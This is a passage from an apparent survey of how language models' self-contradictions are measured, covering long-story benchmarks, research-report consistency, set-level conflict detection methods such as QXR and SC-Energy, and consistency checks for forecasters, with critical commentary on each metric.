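In practice, this ranking mostly rewards length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averages 0.37 errors per story, so at least 63% of its stories have no reported errors, as do at least 91% of GPT-5's. The quality score for these stories is just their word count. DOME, a system that writes from an outline and stores story facts in a graph, has nearly twice the error density of GLM-4.6 but a better average rank, because its stories are much longer. The formula also has no upper limit. LongWriter-Zero, a model trained to produce very long texts, exceeds the requested maximum by more than 3,000 words on average and still has the third-best rank.

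*ConWriter* (2026), which describes a system for writing long stories, uses a simpler remedy. It interprets the density alongside the length of the output, so that a model doesn't look consistent merely because it stopped early. None of these remedies accounts for vagueness. A story that never mentions an age, a date or a distance has fewer chances to contradict itself than a detailed story of the same length, so it will tend to score better.

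*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) reports that the benchmark's released code counts how many of 19 error subtypes occur at least once in a story. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) describes the metric in the same way. Under this rule, three characters changing eye colour in one story counts as a single error.

### Where models contradict themselves

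The systems in the original tests date from 2025 or slightly earlier. For most of them, the most common errors concerned factual details or the timeline and plot. Factual details accounted for more than half of GPT-5's error density, and timeline and plot accounted for more than half of GPT-4o's. Most systems also had their highest error density on prompts that supply only a minimal premise. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, made 0.67 errors per 10,000 words on these prompts and 0.39 when it continued an existing story.

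Some kinds of error tend to occur together. Errors in factual detail correlated with errors in characterization (0.30) and world-building (0.26), while errors in style had almost no correlation with any other category. Li and colleagues infer that stylistic errors have separate causes, which is plausible, although even the strongest of these correlations is modest.

The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length, but the correlation was 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and only 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

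Li and colleagues recorded how far into a story a fact first appears and how far in the story contradicts it. These facts usually first appear 15% to 30% of the way through. They report that most contradictions come between 40% and 60%, but their average positions for seven subtypes are somewhat earlier, and only two of those averages fall in that range.

The average distance between the two contradictory passages depends on the type of error. It is 31% of the story for geography (about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story) and 30% for dates and seasons, but under 5% for confusions of perspective. A model therefore needs better memory of earlier chapters to avoid errors of geography and time, but it could catch most confusions of perspective by rereading the last few paragraphs.

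Li and colleagues also looked for a warning sign of errors in the model's probabilities. They used Shannon entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. It is 0 bits if one word is certain and 1 bit if two words are equally likely. For two Qwen models, passages with errors had higher average entropy than the whole text, by 12% for the larger model (1.28 bits against 1.14) and 19% for the smaller one (1.28 against 1.07). They suggest that a system could check for errors whenever entropy rises above a threshold.

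These averages don't show that such an alarm would work. Names, numbers and dates are hard to predict even when they are right, and passages with factual errors contain many of them. A better test would compare wrong details with correct details of the same kind and report how many false alarms a given threshold produces.

### Newer models and longer stories

Wan and Chen used 100 of the benchmark's prompts to test two models from 2026. Stories of about 10,000 words that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote in one go had 9.3 contradictions per 10,000 words, and those by GPT-5.6 Luna had 8.0. Counting subtypes, as the released code does, gives 6.2 and 5.4. Li and colleagues had reported 0.54 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.11 for GPT-5.

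Models are unlikely to have become so much worse within a year. Wan and Chen used a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and modified its instructions. They also accepted only stories within 20% of the requested length. The new judge is probably better at finding errors, but it also raises false alarms. As a control, they inserted 24 pairs of compatible statements into stories. The judge reported 19 of these pairs as errors, mostly as a shift in style caused by the insertion, including six as the kind of contradiction they were checking for. It also tended to list one real contradiction under several subtypes. Error densities are therefore comparable only when the judge and its instructions are the same.

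The new results do agree with the old ones on which errors are common. In the stories that the two models wrote in one go, timeline and plot errors were the most common, followed by errors in factual detail. Style errors made up less than 5% of the total.

Wan and Chen also found that errors per 10,000 words stop being a fair measure for very long stories. When the judge read whole stories by an early version of their writing system, it reported an average of 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000. Reported errors per 10,000 words therefore fell by about half between the shortest and longest stories, from 1.78 to 0.91. Wan and Chen attribute this drop to the judge, which cannot list every contradiction in so long a text.

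Their solution is to score only the last 10,000 words or so. They insert a marker into the story and tell the judge to report a contradiction only if its later passage comes after the marker. The judge can still use everything before the marker as evidence. The exception is abandoned plot elements, which the judge has to look for in the whole story.

By this measure, contradictions became denser as stories grew longer, at least when the stories were written with one common method. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote chapter by chapter using a running summary of the plot, the density rose from 9.2 at 10,000 words to 11.8 at 100,000. With Wan and Chen's system, which keeps structured notes on characters, past events and unresolved plot threads, the density was 6.4 at 10,000 words and 7.2 at 100,000, with higher values in between.

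A judge also has to keep track of the early chapters to detect that a late one contradicts them. To test this, Wan and Chen planted 120 explicit contradictions, some with more than 100,000 words between the two statements. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported every one under some category. A weaker judge they had tried earlier found 93% of such contradictions in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words and 53% in stories of 50,000 to 100,000. The planted statements were conspicuous, so the perfect score may not carry over to subtler errors.

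### Contradictions in research reports

The same kind of count works for non-fiction. In *TVIR*, Ma, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested nine "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with references. The 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, call for charts and images as well as text. For one of the ten measures, factual and logical consistency, a GPT-5.2 judge counts the contradictions it finds within each report, and the count determines a score between 0 and 100.

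A count of contradictory pairs needs a rule for repetition, because reports tend to give the same figure several times. Suppose a report puts the size of a market at $4 billion in its summary and its conclusion, and at $5 billion in the main text. This makes two contradictory pairs but only one disagreement. The sensible rule is to count each disagreement once, however often it is restated, since otherwise a report would lose points simply for having a summary.

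Consistency scores ranged from 76.2 to 92.4. The commercial system Manus-1.6 scored highest. The version of Ma and colleagues' own system that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest consistency score but the best overall score of the nine. Because the measure starts from the number of contradictions, a long report has more opportunities to lose points than a short one.

Unlike a story, a research report can also be checked against its sources, and the two checks gave very different results. Ma and colleagues had the judge decide whether each cited reference supported the statement attached to it. Gemini-3-Pro Deep Research scored 88.5 for consistency but only 15.0 for citation support. The version of their own system built on GLM-4.7 had the best citation support, at 68.6, but the second-lowest consistency score, at 80.2.

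## The case for judging all the claims together

Suppose a text states that Ana is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Cara, and Cara is taller than Ana. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot, because Ana would have to be taller than herself. As with the Norvane profile, a search for contradictory pairs finds nothing wrong, and a fact-checker can reject the text only by finding out how tall the three people are.

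Song and colleagues give an example that isn't circular. A train arrives at either 8 AM or 9 AM, it does not arrive at 8 AM, and it does not arrive at 9 AM. Again, any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot. Asking whether the whole set can be true would address this, but a judge then has to combine many claims correctly, and a tester usually also wants to know which of them conflict.

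### Why no fixed group size is enough

He and colleagues prove that pairwise checks can fail on claim sets of many sizes. Their construction has N variables (at least three), each with only N − 1 possible labels. Each of the N(N − 1)/2 claims states that a different pair of variables has different labels. With N = 4, the variables could be four meetings and the labels three time slots, with six claims that each put two of the meetings in different slots.

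Any two of these claims can be true together, using only two slots. If they concern four different meetings, as "A and B differ" and "C and D differ" do, A and C can take the first slot and B and D the second. If they share a meeting, as "A and B differ" and "A and C differ" do, A can take the first slot and B and C the second. But the six claims can't all be true, because they would require four different slots and there are only three.

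Checking larger groups doesn't solve the problem. If the tester drops the claim that A and B differ, those two meetings can share a slot and the other two can have one each, so the remaining five claims are consistent. The same holds for dropping any other claim. The six claims therefore form a minimal inconsistent subset, and a checker that examined every group of five would find no conflict. With five meetings and four slots, the conflict takes ten claims. For any group size a tester chooses, a large enough N gives an inconsistent set that passes.

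In a second construction by He and colleagues, the consistency of the whole set can depend on each claim. The construction can be pictured as a row of lamps, each on or off. Each claim states either that a lamp is in the same state as the one before it or that it is in the opposite state, and a final claim states that the last lamp is in the same state as the first. The set is consistent only if the number of "opposite" claims is even. Changing any one claim from "same" to "opposite" changes whether the set is consistent, so a judge that overlooks a single claim may get the answer wrong.

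A long text can be inconsistent even if each half passes a consistency check, because claims in one half can conflict with claims in the other. If the first two claims about height are in one chapter and the third is in another, the book is inconsistent even though each chapter is consistent on its own.

### Beliefs, rules and a solver

Before researchers asked language models to judge whole sets of claims, they combined the models with solvers, programs that search for the best way to satisfy many constraints. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) stored a model's yes-or-no answers as "beliefs", each weighted by the model's confidence, and added weighted rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". A weighted MaxSAT solver then labelled each statement true or false to minimise the total weight of the answers it overruled and the rules it broke.

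In one of their cases, the model answered that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Suppose its confidence is 0.9 for "plant", 0.9 for "tree" and 0.7 for "vertebrate", and each rule has a weight of 1. One rule makes every tree a plant. Two more, one in each direction, prevent anything from being both a plant and a vertebrate. With these invented weights, the main options are:

| Option | What it overrules or breaks | Cost |
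|---|---|---|
| Keep all three answers | Both rules separating plants from vertebrates | 2.0 |
| Reject "vertebrate" | That answer | 0.7 |
| Reject "plant" | That answer and the rule about trees | 1.9 |
| Reject "plant" and "tree" | Both answers | 1.8 |

The solver correctly rejects "vertebrate" because the answer about trees increases the penalty for rejecting "plant". Comparing only "plant" and "vertebrate" would have shown that one of them had to be rejected, but not which one.

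Kassner and colleagues tested this on 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants, with 2,612 rules. They measured consistency as the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied. A rule applies if its condition is labelled true in the answers. If 40 rules apply and the answers violate ten, consistency is 75%. Answering "no" to everything would violate no rules, so it makes sense to report accuracy too, as they did.

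The solver raised consistency from 72.5% to 96.0% and the F1 score for true statements (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) from 69.3 to 85.8. Adding relevant earlier answers to each new prompt brought F1 to 86.6. Without the solver, the model made many errors that were easy to correct, such as accepting that a poodle is a bathroom. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true.

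Making the answers consistent sometimes made correct ones wrong. The model had correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this. Rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak rules linking such traits to cats together outweighed a strong rule against classing a rat as a cat.

The rules in BeliefBank came mostly from an existing database, with manual filtering. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) replaced them with the output of an NLI model. The paper's system, ConCoRD, collects several candidate answers to each question, uses the NLI model to label the relationship between candidates for different questions, and then chooses one answer per question.

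Their illustration asks for the capitals of Afghanistan and Georgia, and the model's favourite answer to both is Tbilisi. Each candidate contributes its odds, p / (1 − p), to the score of a combination. Each relationship that the combination violates multiplies the score by 1 minus the NLI model's confidence in that relationship. Suppose the model gives Tbilisi 0.6 and Kabul 0.4 for Afghanistan, and Tbilisi 0.8 and Batumi 0.2 for Georgia. The NLI model is 90% confident that the two Tbilisi answers contradict each other. Leaving out a tuned setting that balances the two models, the scores are:

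| Afghanistan | Georgia | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | 1.5 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.60 |
| Kabul | Tbilisi | 0.67 × 4 = 2.67 |
| Tbilisi | Batumi | 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.38 |
| Kabul | Batumi | 0.67 × 0.25 = 0.17 |

ConCoRD therefore changes the first answer to Kabul.

On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised the F1 of one model from 0.831 to 0.914 and its consistency from 0.835 to 0.920. With the collected rules instead of the NLI model's labels, consistency was slightly higher (0.934) but F1 was lower (0.862). On groups of related questions about images, ConCoRD raised the accuracy of one model from 65.6% to 70.6% and the share of "perfectly consistent" groups from 36.0% to 40.9%. A group counts as perfectly consistent only if every answer is correct, so this is really a stricter test of accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the measure excludes groups whose wrong answers agree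 with each other.

ConCoRD evaluates all the candidates together, but it detects conflicts between answers to different questions by comparing them in pairs. If its NLI model correctly labelled the three claims about height, it would find no contradiction between any two of them, and ConCoRD would keep all three. The solver helps to decide which claim to drop when two conflict, but it can't detect a conflict that appears only among three or more claims.

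Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024), in *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, also start from pairs. They had two versions of ChatGPT rate pairs of claims from 0 (inconsistent) to 10 (consistent), and they propose using sheaf theory, a branch of mathematics about when overlapping pieces fit into a whole, to combine such ratings. One test used three claims: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. Any two of these claims are compatible, and only the three together conflict. Huntsman and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they argue that blue and red would have to be the same if every pair were perfectly consistent.

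ChatGPT did sometimes give a lower rating to the pair about flat planets. One explanation from GPT-4 was that the two claims might imply a red sky on earth. A judge that draws on background knowledge can thus detect a conflict without being given the third claim, but only if that knowledge includes the claim, which it wouldn't in the example of Ana, Ben and Cara.

A fact-checker can use similar methods without testing whether claims are consistent with each other. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) uses the relationships between each claim in an answer and retrieved passages to estimate the probability that the claim is true. Every claim starts with a probability of 0.5. In the paper's example, one passage supports a claim and another contradicts it more strongly, which lowers its probability to 0.32. When a third passage contradicts the second, the probability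 rises to 0.59.

Using Llama 3.1 70B, FactReasoner identified supported claims in ChatGPT biographies with an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.73 for FActScore's method. The gain came from comparing each claim with all the passages rather than only those retrieved for it. Adding relationships between passages did not change F1, because most passages agreed with each other. FactReasoner has no direct links between claims, so if it found no relevant passages for the Norvane profile, every claim would stay at a probability of 0.5.

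### Training a network on whole sets

Song and colleagues trained a model to judge a set directly. Their Set-Consistency Energy Network, or SC-Energy, reads all the statements in random order and produces a single number, the "energy", which should be low for consistent sets and high for inconsistent ones. In training, it receives a consistent set C and an inconsistent set I, and the loss is

max(0, E(C) − E(I) + α)

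where α is the required gap. If α is 1 and the energies are 0.2 and 0.7, the loss is 0.5. It falls to zero once the inconsistent set scores at least 1 higher. Training also uses merged sets, so that the network learns to give higher energy to a set with two conflicts than to a set with one. A threshold then converts the energy into a verdict.

Song and colleagues built two datasets for this task. Set-LConVQA contains questions and answers about objects, and every inconsistent set includes a conflicting pair, such as one answer that says a desk is brown and another that says it is pink. Set-SNLI combines sentences using logical templates like the one in the train example, and some of its inconsistent sets contain no conflicting pair. The test data for each starts with 200 consistent and 200 inconsistent sets, and the researchers also merged up to four sets at a time.

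The results below are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for consistent and inconsistent sets. Both networks were trained on both datasets.

| Method | Set-LConVQA | Set-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, pair by pair | 0.566 | 0.493 |
| GPT-4o, whole set | 0.926 | 0.710 |
| Energy network, pair by pair | 0.440 | 0.534 |
| SC-Energy, whole set | 0.969 | 0.941 |

A perfect pairwise judge would have found every conflict in Set-LConVQA, so the low pairwise scores there must come from errors on individual pairs. Song and colleagues report that pairwise checking tended to label sets inconsistent, since one flagged pair is enough. Merging four sets gives about 14 statements, or 91 pairs. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of compatible pairs, and its errors are independent, it will reject a consistent merged set 84% of the time. Judging the whole set at once can therefore help even when every conflict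 is between two statements.

Song and colleagues assume that merging consistent sets gives a consistent set, but the questions come from different pictures. One set may describe a brown desk and another a black one. If both refer only to "the desk", the merged set looks inconsistent even though it is labelled "consistent".

SC-Energy's scores also depend on training with similar examples. When trained only on Set-LConVQA, it scored 0.987 on that dataset but 0.432 on Set-SNLI. Adding 200 Set-SNLI examples to the training data raised its Set-SNLI score to 0.727. An ordinary classifier that took whole sets as input and was trained on both datasets did about as well as SC-Energy, with scores of 0.913 and 0.967.

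The energy score was more useful for finding the faulty statement. SC-Energy identified exactly the right statements in 92.3% of cases, compared with 78.4% for the classifier and 73.4% for GPT-4o. This test used sets in which removing one particular statement restores consistency, as when "the desk is pink" conflicts with two other answers. The test wouldn't suit the Norvane profile, where removing any one of the three conflicting claims restores consistency.

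### How QXR finds and removes conflicts

He and colleagues start from a practical question: if a set of claims is inconsistent, which ones should a system keep? Their method, QXR (Query-eXplain-and-Repair), needs no special training. It uses an LLM judge that reads a group of claims and answers only "consistent" or "inconsistent", and it repeats three steps:

1. Ask the judge whether each scope is consistent.
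2. In each scope that the judge calls inconsistent, search for a minimal inconsistent subset.
3. Delete a small set of claims that includes at least one from every subset found, then return to the first step.

The process stops when the judge calls every scope consistent.

For the second step, QXR uses QuickXplain, an algorithm from 2004. Add an irrelevant claim, that Ana plays chess, to the three about height. The algorithm splits the four claims into halves:

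- First half: Ana is taller than Ben; Ana plays chess.
- Second half: Ben is taller than Cara; Cara is taller than Ana.

The algorithm keeps the second half as background and checks which claims in the first half are necessary for the conflict. Removing "Ana is taller than Ben" makes the remaining claims consistent, so that claim is part of the conflict. Removing the claim about chess leaves the rest inconsistent, so the algorithm discards it. The algorithm then uses "Ana is taller than Ben" as background and finds that both claims in the second half are also necessary. Because it keeps one half as background while searching the other, it finds conflicts that span both halves.

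The third step is a "hitting set" problem. Suppose the conflicts are {a, b}, {a, c} and {d, e}. Deleting *a* resolves the first two and deleting *d* resolves the third, so two deletions are enough. Finding the smallest set of deletions is computationally hard in general. QXR repeatedly deletes the claim that appears in the most unresolved conflicts. With m conflicts, this deletes at most 1 + ln m times as many claims as necessary. He et al. suggest giving claims different deletion weights, so that those from less reliable sources are deleted first. Without such weights, QXR doesn't take into account which claims are more likely to be true.

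The main expense is calls to the judge. With a perfect judge, finding a conflict of size k among N claims takes a number of calls proportional to k log N. No method based on yes-or-no answers can do much better when conflicts are small. There are 4,060 possible groups of three among 30 claims, and each answer can at best halve the possibilities, so identifying the right group takes at least 12 answers in the worst case. For the whole process, the number of calls grows at most in proportion to

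rounds × scopes × k log N

By comparison, checking every pair takes 435 calls for 30 claims and 4,950 for 100.

These guarantees assume that the judge is always right, and in particular that adding claims to a set never changes its verdict from inconsistent to consistent. An LLM judge can violate both assumptions. In the experiments, QXR queried the judge only once about each group.

### QXR against asking once

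The alternative is to show a model all the claims and ask it to return the largest consistent subset. He and colleagues compared the two methods on groups of about 30 claims from VitaminC and FEVER, two fact-checking datasets. They scored the claims that each method kept:

precision = valid claims kept / all claims kept

recall = valid claims kept / all valid claims

When a set of claims had several minimal repairs, He et al. scored each method against the repair closest to its output. Suppose a set has 30 claims and the best repair deletes four. A model that returns 16 of the remaining 26 claims and no others has a precision of 1, but its recall is only 16/26, or 0.62, and its F1 is 0.76. It has removed every contradiction, but also ten claims that it should have kept. He et al. call this "over-pruning" and found it to be the most common failure when a model judges all the claims at once.

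The F1 scores were:

| Judge | VitaminC, asked once | VitaminC, QXR | FEVER, asked once | FEVER, QXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.912 | 0.965 | 0.889 | 0.980 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.915 | 0.960 | 0.907 | 0.978 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.762 | 0.966 | 0.944 | 0.962 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.611 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.964 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.837 | 0.981 | 0.897 | 0.983 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.954 | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.985 |
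| Mistral Large 2 | 0.739 | 0.972 | 0.865 | 0.976 |

QXR did better in 13 of the 14 comparisons. The exception is Opus 4.6 on FEVER, where a single question already gave a nearly perfect result and QXR lowered both precision and recall.

The comparison lacks a necessary baseline, which is to keep every claim. The VitaminC sets average 28.1 claims and need about four deletions, so keeping everything gives a precision of about 0.86, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.92. Six of the seven models scored lower than that when asked once. On FEVER, keeping everything gives an F1 of about 0.94, and four models scored lower. QXR beat this baseline every time, but on VitaminC its margin was roughly 0.05, well below the largest gaps in the table.

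The largest gap, for Opus 4.6 on VitaminC, is also the least typical. The model's precision when asked once was 0.654, while the other six models all scored above 0.95. Even a random selection of claims would have had a precision of about 0.86 or more, so over-pruning can't explain this result. Some responses may have scored zero because they weren't usable lists. He et al. suggest that VitaminC is harder because its contradictions rest on small factual edits, but this wouldn't make a model worse than chance.

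He and colleagues tested different prompts for the single question on part of VitaminC, including step-by-step reasoning and worked examples. These generally still led to over-pruning, and the choice of examples mattered a good deal. With the original prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.806 on this part and 0.912 on the full set, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.958 and 0.915. Because scores can shift this much between the part and the full set, small differences between models or methods mean little.

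A third test used RAMDocs, a collection of queries whose retrieved passages disagree. QXR raised F1 for four of five models, for example from 0.724 to 0.863 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, F1 fell from 0.882 to 0.870. With that model, recall rose from 0.814 to 0.854 but precision fell from 0.962 to 0.887, so QXR kept more good passages but also more bad ones. The better method depends on whether losing a claim or leaving a contradiction does more harm.

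### Do larger conflicts occur in practice?

The proof that checking pairs is insufficient doesn't establish that conflicts among three or more claims are common, and the experiments with QXR provide little evidence of how common they are. Every conflict planted in VitaminC is between two claims, so a perfect pairwise checker would find them all. QXR's success there shows that it helps to locate a conflict before deleting anything. In FEVER, each conflict is between a claim and the evidence that refutes it. That evidence may contain more than one sentence, but He and colleagues don't report how many of these conflicts involve three or more statements. In RAMDocs, two passages with incompatible answers are enough for a conflict.

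He and colleagues also left out a pairwise comparison, arguing that pairwise methods are expensive and don't by themselves return the largest consistent subset. Checking every pair in a set of 30 claims takes 435 calls, which is expensive but possible. Running the same judge on every pair and deleting claims in the same way would show how much of QXR's advantage comes from considering larger groups.

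Set-SNLI includes conflicts with no contradictory pair, but Song and colleagues built them from templates. They also tested GPT-4o's own answers to related questions about cause and effect, and found that 48.9% of the sets of answers were inconsistent. SC-Energy classified 68.7% of these sets correctly, compared with 59.9% when GPT-4o checked its own answers. But the questions came from swapping words such as "more" and "less" to produce pairs with opposite expected answers, so the 48.9% rate is not evidence of conflicts that appear only when three or more answers are considered together.

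To measure directly how many claims are involved in each conflict, researchers could search ordinary model outputs for minimal inconsistent subsets, have people confirm them, and count the claims in each. Benchmarks that compare passages in pairs can't provide these counts because they don't look for larger conflicts. Texts that combine dates with ages, totals with their parts, or schedules with durations are likely places to find them.

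The size of a conflict also depends on how the tester splits the text. The Norvane profile contains a conflict of three atomic claims, but two of them, the founding year and Hallam's age at the founding, appear in the same sentence. A checker that compared whole sentences would need only two sentences to find it. Splitting a text into smaller claims makes each one easier to look up, but it can turn a contradiction between two sentences into one that can't be found by comparing claims in pairs.

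## The case for comparing a model's answers to related questions

The Norvane profile contradicts itself only because the model happened to mention Hallam's age when she founded the company. Without that detail, the profile would pass every consistency check, even if the model would still answer "24" when asked her age at the founding. To look for contradictions that don't appear in a single text, a tester can ask separate questions whose answers have a known logical link and check the answers against each other, much as BeliefBank did with its rules about animals and plants.

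This approach also makes models easier to compare, because they all answer the same questions and can't avoid contradictions by writing less. The tester also knows in advance which answers belong together. To find the conflict in Norvane's dates, she asks for the birth year, the founding year and the age in three prompts and checks them with one subtraction, instead of searching through 502 groups of claims. But she finds only the conflicts she thought to ask about.

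### Rules that hold without an answer key

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such checks for tasks where nobody knows the right answer, either because the model is better than any human or because the event lies in the future. Each rule states that if some inputs stand in a relation P, the true answers must stand in a relation Q, whatever those answers are. A model f follows the rule if, for all inputs,

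P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

In one example from Fluri and colleagues, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. It must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, since no team can win without doing so. If it gives 40%, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, although the tester can't tell which. They mainly use rules without exceptions, so that every violation is a real error, and accept that they will miss other errors.

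Five kinds of rule are common in tests of language models:

| Check | Linked questions | What the answers must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Will it rain in Leeds tomorrow? Will Leeds get rain tomorrow? | Same answer, or equal probabilities |
| Negation | Will it rain in Leeds tomorrow? Will Leeds have no rain tomorrow? | Opposite answers, or probabilities that add up to 1 |
| Implication | Will Argentina win the World Cup? Will it survive the group stage? | "Yes" to winning requires "yes" to surviving, which must be at least as probable |
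| Transitivity | Is a golden retriever a dog? Is every dog a mammal? Is a golden retriever a mammal? | "Yes" to the first two requires "yes" to the last |
| Mutual exclusion | Is Paris in France? Is Paris in Germany? | At most one "yes", or probabilities that add up to no more than 1 |

The transitivity check can catch a conflict that comparing answers in pairs would miss, such as when a model answers "yes", "yes" and "no" to the questions about golden retrievers.

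Fluri and colleagues first tried their approach on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. It rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling changes nothing about the game, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 random such positions, the rating moved by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. Giving the program eight times as much search cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

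The failure rate also depended on how the tester searched for failures. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the positions that cause the most inconsistency, found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. A consistency rate therefore depends on the questions tested as well as the model.

The same approach exposed errors in language models. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 forecast sporting records that got worse in some later years, which is impossible for a record. When GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions, it was sometimes more likely to release a suspect who had committed more crimes. The rule that more crimes should not make release more likely is weaker than the others because it rests on a legal norm rather than on logic.

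### Betting against incoherent forecasts

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a forecasting benchmark with ten checks. It works in five steps:

1. Collect base questions. The researchers used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. All had known outcomes by September 2024, after the training data of the tested models ended.
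2. Have GPT-4o write logically linked questions, such as the negation of a base question or the combination of two base questions with "and".
3. Where a group combines several base questions, keep the most relevant combinations. This avoids questions such as how much SpaceX will be worth given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice production.
4. Have a model reject groups whose questions lack the intended logical link.
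5. Put each question to the forecaster in a separate prompt and score the probabilities as a group.

The score is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Suppose a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the same election. Someone who bets against both forecasts at those odds makes money whoever wins.

The benchmark measures the profit by treating the forecasts as prices in an artificial market. The trader can replace each forecast with her own. For each question, she receives ln(new / old), where "new" is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred and "old" is the probability the model gave it. She gains if her probability was higher than the model's and loses if it was lower.

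Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, and the trader changes both to 0.5. If the event happens, she loses 0.18 on the first question, since ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.18. The right answer to the second question is "no", which the model gave only 0.4, so she gains ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.22. Her profit is 0.04. If the event doesn't happen, she gains 0.22 on the first question and loses 0.18 on the second, so her profit is the same.

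In general, with a forecast *a* for the event and *b* for its negation, she chooses coherent probabilities that earn the same amount either way. The resulting violation score is

V = −2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

For forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6, this gives −2 ln(0.98), or about 0.04. For 0.9 and 0.9, it gives −2 ln(0.6), or about 1.02. The sum of the forecasts exceeds 1 by four times as much in the second case (0.8 instead of 0.2), but the violation is 25 times as large.

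The formula also penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 miss a total of 1 by 0.1, as do forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, but the violation is about 0.01 for the first pair and 0.06 for the second. This makes sense because giving something a 1% chance when it should be 11% is a serious mistake.

Paleka and colleagues count a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure, which allows for small random differences between answers. Even so, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check on 58% of the question groups from forecasting sites and 52% of those from news articles.

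### Coherence and accuracy

The known outcomes made it possible to test whether more coherent forecasters were also more accurate. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25. They tested eight models, some with more than one style of prompt, and excluded any forecaster that scored worse than 0.25. A positive correlation in this table means that forecasters with larger violations were less accurate:

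| Check | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

An alternative measure of violation, based on standard deviations, had overall correlations of 0.85 and 0.66 with the Brier score. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. Violations therefore predicted the Brier score better than MMLU error rates did, though only modestly better with the trader's measure. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few forecasters and that part of the correlation exists because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

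The conditional check compares three forecasts. If a model gives 0.5 to P and 0.4 to Q given P, it must give 0.2 to both happening to be consistent. A forecaster that always answers 50% fails this check, because its first two answers imply 0.25 for both happening and it answers 0.5. It would still pass seven of the ten checks, including negation, paraphrase and implication, even though its answers use no information about the world. A benchmark built only from those seven could give it a perfect score.

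Paleka and colleagues built a system to make a model's forecasts more consistent. It generates linked questions, finds the trader's preferred probabilities and returns those instead of the model's own. With GPT-4o-mini, this reduced violations of the consistency checks the system used, but did not reliably reduce violations of other checks or improve accuracy, as measured by the Brier score.

### Rewording a question without changing its logic

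Forecasts are probabilities, but most of what models write is a plain assertion. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, use 350 families of five questions, each with a base question and four reformulations. In one family, the base question states that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and that it is raining. It then asks whether the ground is wet. The reformulations are:

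- **Contrapositive:** the rule becomes "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining".
- **Double negation:** the question becomes whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet.
- **Negation flip:** the question becomes whether the ground is not wet, so the right answer changes to "no".
- **Passive voice:** the question becomes whether the ground is "made wet", which changes the wording but not the logic.

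A family counts as consistent only if all five answers are correct. The results, from April 2026, were:

| Model | Base questions correct | Families consistent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
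| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Some gap between the columns is inevitable, because a model has five chances to make a mistake in each family. If GPT-5.4 answered every version as accurately as the base question and its errors were independent, about 94.6% of families would be consistent. Its actual rate is eight points lower, and GPT-5.4-mini's is 34 points lower, so the reformulations themselves cause errors.

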